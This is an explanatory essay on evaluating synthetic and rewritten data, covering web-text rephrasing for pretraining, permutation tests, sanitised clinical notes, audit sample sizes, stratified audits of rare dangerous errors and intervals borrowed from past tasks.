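Random audits have to continue because the model, the sources and the uses can all change. Suppose the vendor of a medical scribe updates its language model, and the new version starts adding "lungs clear" to notes of visits where nobody listened to the patient's chest. Agreement on a follow-up label stays the same. If 5% of notes now contain this error, a clinic that checks 25 random notes a week has a 72% chance of finding one in the first week and a 92% chance within two weeks.

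### Web text rephrased for pretraining

Developers who rephrase web pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, have good reason to rely on task metrics. Hardly anyone reads the rewritten pages. Their purpose is to make a model more capable, and developers can test that by training a model on them and measuring what it can do.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, describe REWIRE, a method for using pages that quality filters would normally discard.

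1. Llama 3.3 70B receives a web page as a "draft", works out its purpose, and writes an improved version.
2. A simple classifier scores the rewrites, favouring text that resembles clear explanations and answers to instructions. The developers keep the top 10%.
3. They mix these rewrites with the top 10% of the original pages and train a model on the mixture.

About 82% of the retained rewrites came from pages that had not been selected. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

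| Training data | MMLU | Average of 22 tasks | World knowledge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 0.326 | 0.420 | 0.513 | 0.234 |
| Best original pages and rewrites | 0.447 | 0.445 | 0.543 | 0.266 |
| Twice as many good original pages | 0.356 | 0.425 | not reported | not reported |

Doubling the supply of good original pages helped less than the rewrites did. MMLU is one of the seven tests behind the world knowledge score, so its large rise probably accounts for much of that score's gain. But smaller models trained only on rewrites had a lower average than those trained only on the best original pages.

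Some of the rewrites are unfaithful to their sources. One source page is spam, with meaningless strings of words around phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Its rewrite is a guide with three methods for putting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. The guide is a fabrication if judged as a record of the page, but it is better training material than the page if its instructions work. Nguyen and colleagues present their rewrite of a page about bloodless surgery as close to its source, but even that rewrite adds a claim that the approach lowers the risk of complications from transfusions.

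The purpose permits additions, but they need to be true, and the classifier in step 2 does not check this. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hallucination and argue from the world knowledge and TruthfulQA scores that the rewrites did more good than harm. These scores are reasonable evidence about widely known facts, which such tests cover, but weak evidence about facts that appear on only a few web pages, because hardly any test questions cover them.

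Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, continued training Llama 2 7B on educational and scientific web pages in Portuguese. They trained one version on only the original pages and another on the originals plus rewrites in four styles. Adding the rewrites raised the average score over 44 tasks by 3.4 points, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the general knowledge score fell from 48.2 to 44.8, and the researchers suspect that rewriting sometimes distorted facts or added noise.

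The experiment used only one model per condition and included no test of statistical significance, so the fall could be due to chance. The overall gain is also hard to interpret, because the model with rewrites was trained on about four times as much distinct text, while the other was trained repeatedly on the same pages. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the fall.

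Some methods from 2026 reward faithfulness directly. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) train a small model to rephrase pages and to turn them into questions and answers or similar formats. They reward it for writing well, staying faithful to the page, and producing text that the model being pretrained can still learn from. A judge model rated 96.1% of the reformatted outputs faithful, compared with 55.0% without the faithfulness reward and 34.8% before this training.

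The same judge supplied the reward, so the 96.1% may be inflated. An independent check based on named entities showed a smaller improvement. The share of outputs scoring above 80% on this check rose from 62% before training to 76% with the full method.

Yu and Xiong found that leaving out the faithfulness reward made the resulting language models worse. They measured how much their method closes the gap between training repeatedly on a small set of pages and training on a large supply of new ones. For a model with 400 million parameters, the method closed 79% of the gap with the faithfulness reward and 39% without it. Fidelity can therefore improve a task metric, but how much depends on the task.

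| Test | Full method | Without the faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| HellaSwag | 38.7% | 36.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| SciQ | 85.4% | 85.7% |

ARC-Easy and SciQ consist of science questions, where one might expect invented facts to do the most damage. A developer who used only those two tests would have seen no reason to keep the reward.

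Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, check for faithfulness at an earlier stage. In their system, a model decides whether to drop a passage, leave it alone, trim it or have it rewritten. When preparing this model's training examples, the researchers used a verifier to check each rewrite for invented facts and lost information. A failed rewrite got up to five more attempts, and they removed rewriting steps that kept failing. The verifier helps the model learn when rewriting is risky, but it does not check the finished system's rewrites.

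*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of synthetic text whose facts are grounded in Wikipedia passages. For 20% of its factual questions, the target answer is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always give one.

For pretraining, a broad set of tests on trained models is adequate evidence that rewrites are useful, provided developers look at the individual scores as well as the average. These tests are not evidence that any particular page is accurate, so someone would need to check each claim in the same corpus before letting a search engine quote from it.

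### Testing a training set with few real records

Tao and colleagues developed a test for when developers of smaller models have plenty of synthetic data but few real cases to test it on.

1. Train one model on the available real data and another, with the same settings, on the real and synthetic data together.
2. Run both models on new real cases, and note how much the second model improves on the first in each case.
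3. Calculate the average improvement.
4. Give each improvement a random plus or minus sign and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
5. If few of these averages are as high as the real one, conclude that the synthetic data helps.

Useless synthetic data should make a test case worse about as often, and by about as much, as it makes one better. If so, randomly flipping the signs of the changes makes no systematic difference to their average. If there are five test cases and all of them improve, only one of the 32 possible patterns of signs gives an average that high, so useless data would produce such a result about 3% of the time.

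Researchers normally have to fix the number of test cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good produces false positives. The new version of the test measures evidence as the money a gambler would have after a series of bets. Researchers can keep adding fresh batches of cases and stop once the gambler has ten times the original stake. If the data is useless, this happens at most 10% of the time.

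In one experiment, the models decided which data packets a wireless network should send first. With 16 real test episodes, the method detected about 66% of the useful synthetic datasets. When it could use more episodes, it detected 78% and used 88 episodes on average. False positives stayed well below 10%. On the radio maps, with squared error as the measure, it detected only 57 of the 123 useful datasets using 50 test maps.

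The method assumes that synthetic data never makes the model worse on average, and that gains and losses are symmetric when the data is useless. Symmetry would fail if, for example, the data helped slightly in most cases but did serious harm in a few. The method also measures usefulness for training, not fidelity, so a dataset can pass even if most of its details are invented.

### A sanitised corpus for unknown analysts

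Suppose a hospital rewrites 50,000 clinic notes to hide patients' identities and releases them to outside researchers. It reports that a classifier puts 97% of the rewritten notes in the same diagnostic category as the originals. This result supports only sorting or counting notes by category. The hospital does not know what other questions the researchers will use the notes to answer, and they will certainly read the notes and probably quote them.

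The hospital could improve the release by publishing the changes it permitted and the error rate for each type of claim, such as drugs, doses, negations and the order of events. Analysts can sometimes correct for a known error rate. Suppose 20% of patients who take a certain drug have a fall, compared with 10% of other patients. Suppose also that one in five rewritten notes that mention the drug belongs to a patient who did not take it, and one in twenty of the other notes belongs to a patient who did. If these errors are unrelated to falls, an analyst will find falls in 18% of the first group and 10.5% of the second, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. The analyst can work back to the true figures from the error rates, but not from the 97% alone.

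The hospital can also keep the originals and rerun important analyses on them before anyone publishes the results. It has to limit the number of reruns to protect patients' privacy. If it can't say in advance which analyses the rewritten notes support, controlled access to the originals is the better choice, as Kulynych and colleagues recommend for such broad purposes.

### A transcript with two uses

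A memory clinic records a patient describing a picture. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a classifier uses the transcript to screen for dementia, and the clinic files the transcript in the patient's record.

For screening, the clinic needs to know how many patients with dementia the classifier misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. It should measure both on people like its own patients, and on far more of them than the 48 people in the ADReSS test set.

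The filed transcript needs separate evidence that it is accurate. A neurologist may compare it with last year's and mistake words the recogniser dropped for a decline in the patient's speech. If the classifier relies partly on the recogniser's mistakes, a more accurate recogniser could improve the transcript but make screening worse.

The simplest solution is to file the recording and the screening result but not the transcript. If doctors want to read the transcript, someone should check it against the recording first. A warning that the transcript is automatic helps, but the warning is lost if someone copies a sentence without it.

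### How many records to audit

In an audit, someone compares randomly chosen outputs with their sources. If a share p of all records is corrupted, the chance that n random records are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, after an audit that finds nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For an audit of 300 records that finds no corrupted records, the limit is 1.0%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of that size would find at least one corrupted record more than 95% of the time. The table gives the limit for audits of three sizes, including audits that find corrupted records.

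| Records checked | None corrupted | One corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The size of the dataset hardly matters if it is much larger than the audit. But a 1% limit still allows 10,000 corrupted records in a million.

The limit covers only the corruption that checkers notice. If they catch 70% of corrupted records, a clean audit of 300 puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.4%. The calculation also assumes independent records. Fifty claims from each of six notes are much weaker evidence than one claim from each of 300 notes, because a model that garbles one sentence of a note often garbles others. If developers fix the errors that an audit finds and run the transformation again, they need a new random sample.

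Requiring an audit to find no errors can also lead to rejecting usable data. If 0.5% of records are corrupted, which may be acceptable, an audit of 300 records will find at least one error 78% of the time. It is better to decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable and to check enough records that a few errors don't determine the result.

### Rare errors with severe consequences

A random audit is a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 automatic transcripts, of which 2,000 concern patients on warfarin, and the recogniser got the dose badly wrong in 20 of those. A random audit of 300 transcripts will include only about six warfarin patients and has a 6% chance of catching at least one of the errors. If the hospital draws all 300 from the warfarin patients, the chance rises to 96%.

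The hospital should identify these patients from their prescriptions, not by searching the transcripts. A search would miss every patient whose transcript lost the word "warfarin", which is one of the errors the audit is meant to find.

It also needs to check some of the other 98,000 transcripts, since nobody can foresee every dangerous error. To estimate the total harm from errors as precisely as possible with a fixed number of checks, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

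N × c × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the size of the group, c is the harm done by one error, and p is the expected error rate. Suppose the expected rates are equal and an error about a warfarin patient does 100 times as much harm. The two groups then get weights of 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 and 98,000 × 1 = 98,000. About two thirds of the checks should go to the warfarin patients, although they make up only 2% of the total. The estimates of harm will be rough, but a plain random sample also rests on an assumption, namely that all errors are equally bad.

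An overall error rate has to weight each group by its true size, or the extra checks on warfarin patients will distort it.

### Borrowing evidence from past tasks

Experts can't always audit a new rewriter before people want to use it. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how past comparisons can substitute for the missing audit. The simplest version of the method has three steps.

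1. For each past task, subtract the estimate based on synthetic data from the estimate based on real data.
2. Sort these gaps from lowest to highest.
3. Add a low gap and a high gap to the synthetic estimate for the new task, which gives the two ends of an interval.

The method assumes the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. With 19 past tasks, the new gap is then equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking. It has a 5% chance of being the lowest and a 5% chance of being the highest, so an interval from the lowest to the highest past gap contains the new gap 90% of the time. A 95% interval needs at least 39 past tasks.

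Tan and Zrnic tested a fuller version, which also allows for sampling error, on opinion surveys with answers simulated by GPT-3.5. The surveys asked people how warmly they felt towards groups such as Republicans or Muslims, on a scale from 0 to 100. The past tasks were 33 questions from 2016. On 33 tasks from 2020, the method's intervals contained the real average 97% of the time, compared with 3% for intervals that treated the simulated answers as real. But the method's intervals were wide, with a median width of 30 points. They were more useful for comparing chatbots, where an automatic rater replaced human voters. The intervals for 73 models had a median width of 6.7 percentage points and contained every model's actual win rate.

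A company could use the simple version for rewriters. Suppose experts have audited 19 earlier rewriters, and their estimates of the share of correct claims ranged from 9 points below a judge model's to 1 point above. If the judge gives the next rewriter 94%, the interval is 85% to 95%.

Label agreement could replace the judge, and the width of the interval would then show how much agreement reveals about fidelity. In the six-claim example, two of the models had equal agreement, but their shares of correct claims were 33 points apart. If both were past tasks and the interval used the lowest and highest gaps, it would be at least 33 points wide, which is too wide to be of much use.

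The guarantee holds on average over tasks, not for each one. A rewriter is not exchangeable with the old ones if it works in a new way, or if the company chose it from many candidates because the judge scored it highly. Tan and Zrnic let users give more weight to similar past tasks, and they prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new task differs more from the old ones. But the size of that difference depends on the new task's real data, which the user does not have.

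A small audit of the new outputs is therefore still worthwhile. Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating one interval from past tasks and another from the new real data, then keeping only their overlap. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the right answer, the overlap contains it at least 90% of the time. If the intervals do not overlap, the new task is probably unlike the past ones.

### Evidence for each use

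| Use | Adequate evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting or sorting records by label, with nobody reading them | Label agreement, including on rare labels | Someone quotes a record or asks a question the label doesn't answer |
| Training one small model | Better results on real cases than with real data alone | The gain disappears under the error measure that matters in practice |
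| Pretraining a language model | Gains on a broad set of tests, with knowledge scores reported separately | Knowledge scores fall, or people start using the rewrites as a reference |
| Release to unknown analysts | Audited error rates for each type of claim, and reruns on the originals | An important result changes when the hospital reruns it |
| Screening from a transcript | Missed cases and false alarms among many new patients | A new recogniser or a different group of patients |
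| Filing a transcript in a patient's record | A check against the recording, with extra checks where errors are dangerous | A severe error in an audit, or an update to the recogniser |
| Adopting a new rewriter of a familiar kind | A narrow interval from past audits, and a small new audit | A new technique, or an audit result outside the interval |
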